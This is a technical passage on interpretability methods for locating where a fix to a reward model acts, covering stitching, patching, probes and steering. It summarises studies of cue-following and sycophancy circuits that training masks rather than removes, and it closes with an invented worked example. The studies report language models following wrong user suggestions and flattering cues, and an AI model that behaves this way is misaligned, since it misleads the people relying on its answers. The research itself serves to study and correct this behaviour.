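The possible causes of a lower slope depend on where the evaluator steers. Steering at the phrase affects everything later in the model, so a routing change, late cancellation or a head change can each lower the slope. When the evaluator steers at the last token, just before the last layers, only late cancellation or a head change can lower it. A slope that falls at the phrase but stays the same at the last token therefore indicates a routing change.

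Sometimes the gap closes even though the shift and the slope stay the same. In the example above, δ·s would still predict a gap of 1.7, while the measured gap is 0.3. The cue must be affecting the reward through something outside this direction. Perhaps the last layers detect the exact words of the phrase and subtract a penalty, which steering along the agreement direction wouldn't trigger.

The steps should stay within the natural range, for example half the shift and the full shift in each direction. If the slopes from these steps differ a lot, a single number doesn't describe the effect of steering. Adding steps to uncued responses and subtracting them from cued ones also shows whether the slope depends on the starting point.

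As a control, the evaluator repeats the test with perhaps 100 random directions of equal length. In the original model, the cue's slope should lie well outside the range of the random slopes. If the random slopes also shrink after the repair, the model has become less sensitive in general, or its reward scale has shrunk.

But random directions are an easy control to beat. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so most random steps barely move the activations along directions the model uses. Differences between the activations of two unrelated uncued responses, rescaled to the same length, are a harder control because they follow directions in which activations vary.

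### States that neither model would reach

The upper layers of a hybrid may get activations unlike any they received in training. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested adding average differences, substituting sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and patching learned subspaces. All three produced activations farther from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

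This doesn't always matter, because an unusual component of the final representation can't affect the reward if it is at right angles to the head's weights. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which adding an average difference gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. A positive output means class A, and the third of the network's three hidden units stays off for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input turns that unit on, and this alone makes the output positive. An evaluator who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network normally uses the added direction to recognise class A.

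Steering a reward model along its cue direction carries the same risk. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing it in varied contexts, since an edit that is harmless in one context can change the answer in another. For a hybrid, the evaluator can measure the distance from each activation above the join to its nearest neighbours among the two parents' natural activations, and compare it with the usual distance between natural activations.

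A hybrid whose cue gap or quality gap falls well outside the range between its parents is also a warning sign. In *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, one hybrid of two language-model checkpoints judged better than either parent. Such a result could come from a real interaction or from mismatched parts, and the share calculation can't distinguish the two.

Stitching the original to the reference model trained on unrelated data should leave the cue gap near 1.7 at every depth, so the evaluator can use any departure from 1.7 to estimate how much joining two fine-tuned versions disturbs the gap. The head-only reference model should give a share of exactly 0% until the evaluator swaps the head.

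### Backup components

Removing a component can cause another to compensate for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the right name. Removing all three lowered the model's margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

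To show that the backups were compensating for the three heads, Gong and colleagues removed those heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is less than the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown, so other components may have compensated when the backups could not.

The same thing could mislead an evaluator testing a reward model. If removing the heads that carry agreement leaves the cue gap at 1.6, those heads may look unimportant even though they normally supply most of the gap. The evaluator should repeat the test with the later components frozen at their recorded outputs. Patching in the repaired model's activations disturbs the network less than deleting a component, but other heads can still react to the patch.

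When the backups are unknown, Gong and colleagues' method ranks each component by how much the effect of removing it grows once the main components have been removed. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The evidence from other circuits is weaker, since the ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests but the average correlation was only 0.12.

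### The dispute over patching a single direction

Patching only one direction within an activation looks more precise than replacing the whole vector, but it can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

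y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The input x reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also contains x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. If we patch the network's activation for x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if that direction normally carried x to the output. The patch gets this result by using the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which never happens in normal use.

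Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on a task like the one with Mary and John. They searched the hidden activations of one MLP block for the direction with the most effect on the answer. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Patching the block's entire hidden activation strengthened the preference by 8%. But in the residual stream, patching a direction found by the same kind of search reduced the preference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% without the part that the relevant attention heads don't read. Patching the full residual-stream vector reduced it by 123.6%.

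*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and shows that the test is too strict. In the three-unit network, even patching h₃, the unit that really carries the number, fails the test. Once the part of h₃'s direction that the output weights ignore is removed, the patch raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of its original effect.

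They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. That objection is weaker for a reward model, where a partial change in score matters even if no ranking flips. This doesn't validate the MLP direction, though, because patching the block's full activation had the opposite effect.

Wu and colleagues' own search also located the information in the residual stream, where their patches changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time, compared with only 4% in the MLP block. Starting with whole residual-stream vectors is therefore safer for a before-and-after comparison. If the evaluator then patches only the cue direction, that direction should be computed from average differences on separate data, because a search for the largest effect on the reward can find a dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments,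 such a search succeeded even after they had replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

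## Studies that traced a fix to its place in the network

Two sets of experiments from 2026 applied several of these diagnostics to the same models, which makes their disagreements easy to see. The experiments used language models that answer questions, not reward models that score responses. They measured how training or a cue moves the model from one answer toward another, instead of measuring a cue gap.

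### Negated statements

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock compares six base language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with the assistants their developers trained from them. The question is whether this further training changed what the models represent or only how they turn it into an answer, which is almost the same question as for a repaired reward model.

One test uses 748 pairs of negated statements about geography. The statements in each pair differ in one fact, so one is true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and the other is false. The model answers "True" or "False", and Laubrock computes a d-prime from the log-odds of these two words, which puts the answers on the same scale as the probes. A d-prime of zero is chance, and a negative value means the model leans more toward "True" for the false statements than for the true ones. The highest d-prime measurable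 with 748 pairs is 4.54.

| Model | Probe before training | Probe after | Answers before training | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes at the last token separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after training. Four base models separated them less well in their answers, and training fixed this. The Gemma figures are less certain because the two Gemma base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words.

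The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" nearly every time, but this doesn't explain the low scores. A constant preference shifts every statement's score equally and leaves d-prime unchanged.

Results from another probe contradict the readout change that the evidence so far suggests. Laubrock trained this probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with d-primes of −1.28 and −1.43. Its direction apparently tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, a probe trained the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05.

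So the representation at the last token had changed. Newly trained probes couldn't show this because they already scored at the ceiling and could use any direction that worked. Moving a probe between models didn't reveal it either, at least in OLMo 2, where Laubrock's probe for negated statements performed just as well in the upper layers when moved between the base and final versions.

### The same repair in different places

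To locate the repair, Laubrock stitched base models to their fine-tuned versions and ran 300 of the pairs through the hybrids. In OLMo 2, d-prime was 0.63 for the base model and 3.20 for the fine-tuned one. Replacing the lowest 8 fine-tuned layers with base layers preserved the repair (3.76), but replacing the lowest 16 removed it (0.38). Apertus lost most of its repair between 8 base layers (4.15) and 12 (1.33), and the rest by 16 (−0.94). The repair therefore depended mainly on weights in layers 9 to 16 of 32.

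Placing the lowest 8 fine-tuned layers of Apertus under base layers also produced 41% of the repair, but reverting the same layers to base in the fine-tuned model removed none of it. A ceiling effect may explain part of this difference, since the measure cannot exceed 4.15 with 300 pairs and would hide a small loss.

Patching then showed which tokens carried the repair. Using 100 pairs, Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model for one group of tokens at one layer at a time. In OLMo 2, this transferred the following shares of the repair:

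| Tokens replaced | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Everything after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

At layer 12, the statement's tokens carried most of the repair, and the base model's upper layers could turn them into the right answer, so fine-tuning had changed the encoding. This change does not seem to require the model to have the question before it reads the statement. The prompt in this test put the question first, but when Laubrock put the statement first, the statement tokens still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12.

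In Apertus, by contrast, patching the statement tokens never transferred more than 23%, while patching the tokens after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. This is consistent with a change in routing or in how the later tokens process what they receive. Laubrock notes that a patch at the later tokens transfers everything they have gathered from the statement up to that layer, so it shows where the difference is at that depth but not which computation produced it. Exchanging the statement's activations at all lower layers at once would separate these two explanations, but Laubrock did not try this.

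OLMo 2 and Apertus are about the same size, and the same stage of training repaired the same failure in both, but at a different place in each network. Finding where one reward model was repaired is therefore weak evidence of where another was, even if both had the same kind of training.

In Gemma 3 4B, patching in only one direction would have misled an evaluator. Patching the trained model's statement activations into the base model repaired it by at most 19%, while patching the base model's into the trained model cut d-prime from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The trained statement activations were therefore necessary there but far from sufficient. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48.

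Laubrock at first patched only layers 8 and 16. At layer 16, patching OLMo 2's statement tokens transferred about a third of the repair in one direction and none in the other, so the repair seemed to be mostly at the later tokens. The peak at layer 12 appeared only in the sweep over 12 layers.

Steering added little evidence. After fine-tuning, the direction separating true from false statements at the last token matched the direction along which the answers vary, with a cosine of 1.0 in both models. Steering along it moved the answers toward the correct one more than steering along control directions did. In the base models, it had no clear effect beyond that of the controls. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, because the difference between true and false statements at that token largely duplicates the model's answer. A cue direction taken from a reward model's final representation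 has the same weakness.

### Human or AI

The same training also made the models worse at another judgment. Laubrock asked them whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Across the six model families, the d-prime of the answers fell by 0.34 on average. Some scores were below chance. On the chat messages, for example, Gemma 3 12B's d-prime fell from −0.36 to −0.81.

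Probes did not have this problem, with median d-primes of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well or better (1.73 on the chats), so the probes may have detected only vocabulary.

Laubrock traced the damage that supervised fine-tuning did to OLMo 2 and Apertus, mostly using the textbook summaries. Fine-tuning had lowered OLMo 2's score from −0.12 to −0.50 and Apertus's from 0.43 to −0.04. These effects are small and near chance, which makes them harder to locate than the repair of negation.

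CKA between base and trained versions of OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3 was 0.97 to 0.999 at the tokens of the text and often much lower at the last token, where the medians were between 0.65 and 0.85. The high scores are weak evidence, as Laubrock notes, because the calculation used the uncorrected formula with 238 texts and about 4,000 coordinates. Pure noise would score about 0.94 under those conditions, by Murphy and colleagues' approximation. The difference between the two positions is more informative than the high scores themselves.

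Moving probes between the models gave a similar contrast. At the text tokens, a probe from one version lost at most 0.15 of d-prime on average when applied to the other. At the last token, it lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. But the text probes were at their ceiling in 89% of the measurements on summaries and 67% on newspaper segments, so much of a loss could have shown up only in the chats, where the largest was 0.16. In the Gemma models, the probes still transferred at the text tokens even though CKA there fell to medians of 0.80 to 0.83.

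Stitching seemed to point to the early layers instead. Apertus recovered fully, to 0.59, when its lowest 8 layers came from the base model and the 24 above were fine-tuned. In OLMo 2, placing the lowest 6 fine-tuned layers under base upper layers was enough to cause the whole loss. At layer 16, however, patching the text tokens had no effect in either model, while patching the tokens of the question and the answer prompt transferred the whole difference.

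These results are compatible because an early layer's weights process every token, including those of the question that follows the text. Changing them can therefore alter what information later passes from the text to the question tokens, while leaving the text tokens almost unchanged. Such stitching amounts to patching every token at one layer, so Laubrock regards the two as views of one kind of intervention, not as independent confirmation.

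In a sweep over layers, the text tokens had no effect at any depth in OLMo 2. In Apertus, they accounted for between a quarter and two thirds of the difference at some layers in the lower half of the network, and none from layer 14 on. The authorship change in OLMo 2 is therefore close to a pure routing change, but in Apertus the encoding of the text seems to have changed as well.

### Hybrids that fall outside their parents' range

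Some of the stitched models behaved like neither parent. Placing the lowest 8 fine-tuned layers of Apertus under base layers gave −0.50, a drop about twice as large as the full one from 0.43 to −0.04. Using only the bottom fine-tuned layer gave 0.73, better than both parents. Among the stitched models tested on the textbook summaries, 6 of the 18 built from Apertus and 4 of the 18 built from OLMo 2 fell reliably outside the range between their parents.

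To test whether stitching itself was responsible, Laubrock ran the same hybrids on true and false statements about diverse facts, a task that training had hardly affected. Apertus hybrids deviated by at most 0.02 and OLMo 2 hybrids by at most 0.08. This rules out general damage from stitching, but not a problem specific to judgments near chance, where a slight disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock acknowledges that the right control would be a judgment near chance that training did not change.

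The location also depended on the test material. On the short chats, putting the lowest 8 base layers into the fine-tuned Apertus model again undid the damage, but producing the damage in the base model took 16 fine-tuned layers instead of 8.

### What the training data changed

To find out whether training data can set the direction of such a change, Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 judgments about who had written a German news article. The labels on these judgments were either correct or random. In a further condition, the model judged the same articles by topic. Each condition had three training runs with LoRA. The d-primes of the answers were:

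| Test texts | No judgments | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chats. The probes' scores barely changed, and on the chats they went from 1.42 in the base model to 1.32 after training.

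Laubrock attributes the failure on the chats to features that separate human from AI writing in news but indicate the wrong answer in chats. To test this explanation, Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's representations of news articles and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-based classifiers predicted the answers less well (0.32 to 0.43). Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answer to features that the base model already had. A reward model that learned to offset a cue in one kind of response could fail in the same way on another kind, even if its features had not changed.

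Fine-tuning on random labels hardly changed the answers to the newspaper segments, but a probe moved between the base and fine-tuned models still lost 0.86 of d-prime at the last token in the upper third of the network. The loss was 0.22 when the training data contained no judgments and 2.09 when the labels were correct. So training on the right format with meaningless labels can reorganise the representation at the last token while barely changing behaviour. The equivalent control for a reward model would be trained on the repair pairs with shuffled preferences, which would reveal more than a control trained on unrelated data alone.

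The experiment doesn't explain the original damage. Its condition without judgments, which used 2% of the conversations in OLMo 2's real fine-tuning data, did not reproduce the decline. Laubrock did find a difference in the real data that might help explain it. The data included 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false but none to judge who had written a text.

### Attention heads that carry cues

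The other experiments concern cues themselves and start from a known mechanism. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong option. The hint was a user's suggestion, an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or an example showing the same question with the wrong label.

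They found two kinds of attention head at the token where the answer begins. *Reader heads* attend mostly to the letter of the option the cue favours. *Writer heads* usually attend elsewhere but carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

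Base models already have these heads. Copying the base model's query and output weights for them into the assistant barely changed how often the assistant followed cues. The heads still receive the assistant's inputs, so this shows only that these weights don't account for the difference.

A final round of reinforcement learning changed how Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B used attention, and it strengthened the effect of cues. Gupta and colleagues took the versions of each model from before and after this round and ran each version with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the readers, leaving every other computation alone. This swap is close to a direct test of routing. For suggested answers, it moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

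In the first round of controls, random sets of six layers in Tulu moved the effect by 63% to 74% if they included the layer with the main writer head, so the chosen layers did not meet a criterion the researchers had set beforehand. In a second round, with that layer excluded, all 20 random sets in each model moved the effect by less than 30%.

### Four ways of training a model to ignore a cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used the same heads to examine four fixes. Each fix trains a model to respond in the same way with and without a cue, but compares a different quantity:

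- **Output matching** (BCT) trains the model to give the answer to the cued prompt that it had given without the cue.
- **Activation matching** (ACT) pulls the residual-stream vectors after the cue toward their values without it.
- **Attention matching** (AttCT) does the same with the attention patterns of each head.
- **Rate matching** (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued option about as often with the cue as without it.

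The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B assistants on 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. They counted how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer that had been right without it. Depending on the method, this rate fell from 49.0% to between 9.1% and 25.7% for Gemma, and from 55.5% to between 4.2% and 35.0% for Llama. Other types of cues lost less influence, and output matching left Llama's average rate for them unchanged at 42.1%.

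Two interventions tested where in the network the fixes acted. In cases where the cue still caused an error, the first reset the attention heads carrying the cue to the outputs they give without it. The second copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, to measure how many of the fixes this reproduced.

| Model and method | Remaining errors corrected by resetting the heads | Fixes from the lowest layers | Layers just before the heads | Layers with the heads | Layers after |
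|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output matching | 84% | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |
| Gemma, activation matching | 84% | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 86% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 91% | – | – | – | – |
| Llama, output matching | 60% | 71% | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama, activation matching | 68% | 73% | 70% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama, attention matching | 69% | 72% | 70% | 14% | 7% |
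| Llama, rate matching | 81% | – | – | – | – |

Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12.1% of the errors. In the original models, resetting the chosen heads had corrected 82% of errors in Gemma and 65% in Llama, so these heads were about as important for the errors that remained after training. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models still used the mechanism after training.

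This holds for the remaining errors, where the fix failed, but it doesn't show that the heads still receive the cue when the fix works. Most of those errors also involved types of cue that the training had not included. For a repaired reward model, an evaluator should also run such a patch on the pairs whose gap closed, restoring the original model's activations to see if the gap returns.

The weight swaps fit the idea that activation and attention matching stop much of the cue before it reaches the heads. The shares for activation matching in Llama add up to 162% because either of the two early blocks could produce most of the fix by itself. Gupta and colleagues did not copy original blocks into the trained models, so they tested whether the trained blocks were sufficient for the fix but not whether they were necessary.

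The share of fixes traced to the lowest layers also depends on how success is measured. For output matching in Llama, these layers reproduced 71% of the fixes by a simple count, but that count includes questions that the hybrid fixed and the trained model did not. Counting only the trained model's own fixes lowers the share to 51%, and measuring the fall in the cued option's probability lowers it to 38%. A reward model's mean cue gap is more like the probability measure than the count.

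Rate matching has no swap figures because it also trained the MLP and output weights. The swap did not copy those weights, so a low share would have been meaningless. The same applies to a reward model whose head or MLP weights changed during the repair.

### Fixes that ignore whether the cue is right

All four methods also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Activation matching reduced the share of correct suggestions that Llama followed from 66% to 18%, and the share of wrong ones from 57% to 15%. Across the methods and models, the drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

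Ignoring the cue minimises the loss, so the training objective does little to encourage any other behaviour. About 80% of the suggestions in training were also wrong. Changing the output-matching targets to account for whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the whole fix instead of making it selective.

The fixes were also narrow, which standard tests would miss. The table shows the percentage of harmful cue-following that each method removed at each position of the suggestion in the prompt, with Gemma's result first and Llama's second.

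| Method | Before the question (as in training) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 95.1 / 72.0 | 88.5 / 45.5 | 40.3 / −15.2 | 18.0 / −20.7 |
| Activation matching | 92.0 / 92.5 | 79.1 / 69.8 | 12.7 / 9.5 | 9.3 / 7.1 |
| Attention matching | 91.2 / 92.0 | 78.4 / 66.5 | 6.4 / 7.4 | 2.5 / 5.4 |
| Rate matching | 92.4 / 97.3 | 91.8 / 92.3 | 54.2 / 74.7 | 38.2 / 61.5 |

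Negative numbers mean the trained model followed the suggestion more than the original did. Suggestions placed before the options lost about as much influence with new wording as with familiar wording, so position mattered more than phrasing. Gemma's rate-matching result is partly an artefact, because the model had come to answer "D" on 54% of uncued questions, which looks like resistance to any suggestion of another letter. With a stricter count, rate matching removed only 18% of the suggestion's influence when it came after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

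With output matching, varying the suggestion's position during training raised the reduction for suggestions at the end of the prompt from 18% to 93% in Gemma and from −21% to 55% in Llama. In Llama, however, the reduction for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

Later training on harmless data brought back some of the cue following, but it also changed the original models, which had never had a fix. After 125 steps, the rate of cue following in Gemma had risen from 11.6% to 18.5% in the model fixed by output matching and from 49.0% to 58.9% in the original. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the original's increase, no method in Gemma showed a relapse larger than the variation between training runs. In Llama, activation matching had the largest remaining increase, but its interval included zero.

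### Failed predictions and technical errors

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and only 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. They expected the reader heads in Gemma to attend at least 30% less to the trained cue after activation or attention matching, but attention fell by only 11% to 14%. It fell by about a fifth on the questions these methods had fixed and by 2% or less on those where the cue still worked, but this difference disappeared when they included the other types of cue. They also predicted that the layers after the heads would reproduce less than 15% of the fixes in Llama. For output matching, those layers reproduced 25%, although the interval ran from just under 15% to 36%.

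The most relevant result for repaired reward models came from a control that used the same target answers and instruction data as output matching but removed the cue from the prompts. In Gemma, this control achieved two thirds of output matching's reduction in following the trained cue, while in Llama it slightly increased cue following. Without this control, an evaluator would attribute most of the general effect of fine-tuning in Gemma to the fix.

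Gupta and colleagues had planned to accept merged adapters if merging left at least 99% of the generated answers unchanged and moved the main rates by no more than 2 percentage points, but 48 of the 51 trained models failed. The lowest agreement was 92.4%, for rate matching in Gemma, where merging also brought back 3 to 6 points of cue following. The models probably failed because rounding to bfloat16 erased many small weight changes. The team reran nearly everything with separate adapters. For a reward model, the hybrids would also need to be built from unmerged adapters, or from adapters merged in 32-bit precision.

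### Older results on preference training

Gupta and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, bypasses the mechanism for toxic output without removing it. They also cite Pandey (2026), who reports that alignment training masks a related sycophancy circuit without removing it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* also counts Pandey's study among those that found many of the relevant heads in base models. These findings agree with the persistence of the cue-carrying heads, but not with the negation repair in OLMo 2, where training changed the representation of the input itself. Whether a fix leaves the old features in place seems to depend on the model and the task.

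### From answers to rewards

The evidence applies most directly to judge models, because a fix in these models can act at the tokens after the responses, and reader heads could attend to the option letters.

In Laubrock's prompts, a question or an answer instruction followed the text, and the tokens there carried much of each change by the middle of the network. A scalar reward model has fewer tokens after the text, since it usually computes its score at the last token of the response or at a marker that closes it. The rest of the response can play the role of those later tokens if the cue is at the start, but almost nothing lies between the cue and the score if the cue is at the end. The strong effect of position in consistency training is a reason to run the patches separately for cues at the start and end of a response.

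When a hybrid in Laubrock's study differed from one parent only in its embeddings, or only in its final normalisation and output layer, its d-prime was within 0.05 of that parent's in 15 of 16 checks. Changes to the output layer therefore contributed very little. Reward models also have a different readout, a head that developers train from scratch, so it may well account for more of a repair, as HARVE's edited heads suggest.

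The training objectives could also favour changes at different places in the network. Consistency training is meant to remove the cue's effect, which blocking the cue early achieves. When repair data always put the cue in the worse response, a reward model can also reduce its loss by penalising the cue. It can't do that if the cue is blocked early, so targeted repairs of reward models may rely more on late changes than the fixes in these language models did.

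Reward models avoid some of the measurement problems. Gupta and colleagues found that the answer read from Llama's first token differed from the answer it generated on up to 19.7% of prompts, partly because Llama often began with a bracket. This mismatch had created a false increase in cue following. A reward model outputs a scalar, so no answer has to be read from its tokens. The scalar also has no ceiling like d-prime's. A small disturbance can reorder answers near chance, but it changes the mean cue gap only slightly.

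Gupta and colleagues identified the cue-carrying heads in Llama 3.1 8B, among other models, and several open reward models start from Llama 3.1 8B. An evaluator could patch the same heads in such a reward model before and after its repair. The heads may matter less there, because they contributed only modestly to sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions, and reward models mostly score free-form text.

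## Reaching a verdict and testing whether the cue can come back

Each diagnostic fails to distinguish at least two kinds of fix under some conditions, so the evaluator has to combine several. The table lists how the repaired model should compare with the original after each kind of fix. "Last token" refers to the activations at the response's last token, just before the last layers.

| Diagnostic | Encoding change | Routing change | Late cancellation | Head change | Fails to separate |
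|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head exchange | all in the feature part | all in the feature part | all in the feature part | all in the head part | the first three |
| Fresh probe | weaker at phrase and last token | weaker at last token only | as before at both | as before at both | late cancellation and head change |
| Original's probe on the repaired model | fails at both | fails at last token only | works at both | works at both | late cancellation and head change |
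| Reward lens, original head | gap never rises | gap never rises | gap rises, then falls | gap rises and stays | encoding and routing |
| CKA on cue differences | lower at both | lower at last token only | lower in the last layers only | exactly 1 everywhere | any of them, if the cue changes evenly in all pairs |
| Stitching repaired lower layers to original upper layers | early layers close the gap | gap closes once middle layers are included | gap closes only with the last layers | gap stays open until the head is swapped | encoding and routing, if early weights redirect later attention |
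| Patching repaired activations into the original | phrase closes the gap | last token closes it, phrase does not | only the final representation closes it | nothing closes it | encoding and routing, if the cue has no fixed position |
| Steering slope | as before at both | lower at phrase only | lower at both | lower at both | late cancellation and head change |

Head exchange and patching are enough to separate all four when the cue has a known position. CKA is the least dependable test because it ignores uniform scaling and shifts in the mean.

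The choice of layer to patch also matters. In *Represented but misread*, the statement's own tokens carried most of OLMo 2's repair at layer 12, but the last token alone carried it only from layer 20 onward (89%). An evaluator who patched only the last token at layer 16 could have mistaken this repair for one made in the later layers.

### The order of work

The following order goes from cheapest to dearest for a 32-layer model and 500 cue pairs.

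1. **Compare the saved weights.** This takes minutes and may rule out a head change straight away.
2. **Run each model once and save the activations.** Saving the vectors for the phrase and the last token after every layer takes about 1 gigabyte per model. Head exchange, the reward lens, probes and CKA all work from these files.
3. **Stitch at every fourth layer.** Seven joins with two hybrids each make 14 runs per response, enough to show roughly which layers matter.
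4. **Patch by position.** Twelve layers, three groups of tokens and both directions make 72 runs per response.
5. **Steer.** With 100 random directions as a control, one step each way, two positions and two models, steering takes 808 runs per response. A sample of 100 responses therefore costs slightly more than patching all 1,000.
6. **Test for a return.** These tests require new training or many newly written responses.

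To repair a bias such as jargon, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on 750 counterfactual examples and 250 ordinary ones, for three epochs with rank-16 adapters. Training a reference model on the same amount of data would probably take less computing than the patching.

### When the diagnostics disagree

Interventions such as head exchange, stitching and patching carry more weight than probe scores, lens curves and CKA values, which only describe activations. An intervention does not carry this extra weight if it fails its own checks, for instance if it also closes the gap when the unrelated-data model replaces the repaired one.

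The evaluator should also drop any diagnostic that failed on the reference models. *UnAct* (2026) gives an example from *machine unlearning*, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Linear probes on image classifiers detected the supposedly forgotten class with an AUROC of at least 0.98 after every unlearning method. But they also reached at least 0.96 on a model retrained without that class, because features learned from the other classes already separated it. The probes therefore couldn't show which methods had removed anything.

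It is still worth finding out why a reading and an intervention disagree, since both may be correct about different things.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a reward model gives 2.0 extra points to responses that open with "I agree with you". Fine-tuning with adapters on the query and value projections and a trainable head lowers this cue gap to 0.2, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.3. The quality gap hardly changes (5.0 before, 4.9 after), and the whole interval lies within the tolerance of 0.5 that the evaluator set beforehand. The cue gap also stays small when the opening is worded differently.

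Swapping the heads gives a gap of 0.3 for the repaired network with the original head, and 1.9 for the original network with the repaired head. The original gap was 2.0, so the change in features contributes −1.7 and the change in the head −0.1, with no interaction. From here on, the evaluator uses the original head on both networks and tries to explain the fall from 2.0 to 0.3.

The readings suggest that the repair acts late in the model. Probes show no change at the phrase. At the last token after layer 24, a newly trained probe is 98.7% accurate on the original model and 97.8% on the repaired one, and the original's probe is 96.8% accurate when applied to the repaired model. The shift along the original probe's direction is 17% smaller in the repaired model, but it also shrank by up to 20% in models fine-tuned on unrelated data. In the reward lens, both models have a gap of 0.1 at layer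 28, and the original's gap rises to 2.0 only after that layer. The evaluator drops CKA because it gave similar scores for all the reference models.

The interventions give a different answer:

| Part exchanged | Gap after putting the repaired part into the original | Share of the fix | Gap after putting the original part into the repaired model | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, layer 12 | 1.9 | 6% | 0.3 | 0% |
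| Last token, layer 24 | 0.3 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% |
| All weights in layers 25–32 | 2.0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0% |

Fine-tuning changed the last token's vector by layer 24. This can't be late cancellation, because the last layers contribute nothing to the fix. Nor is it an encoding change, since the phrase's own vectors are almost unchanged.

To see why the probes failed to detect this, the evaluator compares the cue's average shift at that position in the two models. In suitable coordinates, the shift is (1, 2) in the original and (0.15, 2) in the repaired model, with a spread of 0.5 in each coordinate. The original's last layers add 2 points of reward per unit of the first coordinate and don't use the second. The probes rely mostly on the second coordinate, which the repair didn't change. When the evaluator subtracts the difference between the shifts, (0.85, 0), from the original's cued responses,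 the gap falls by 1.7, which is the full effect of the repair.

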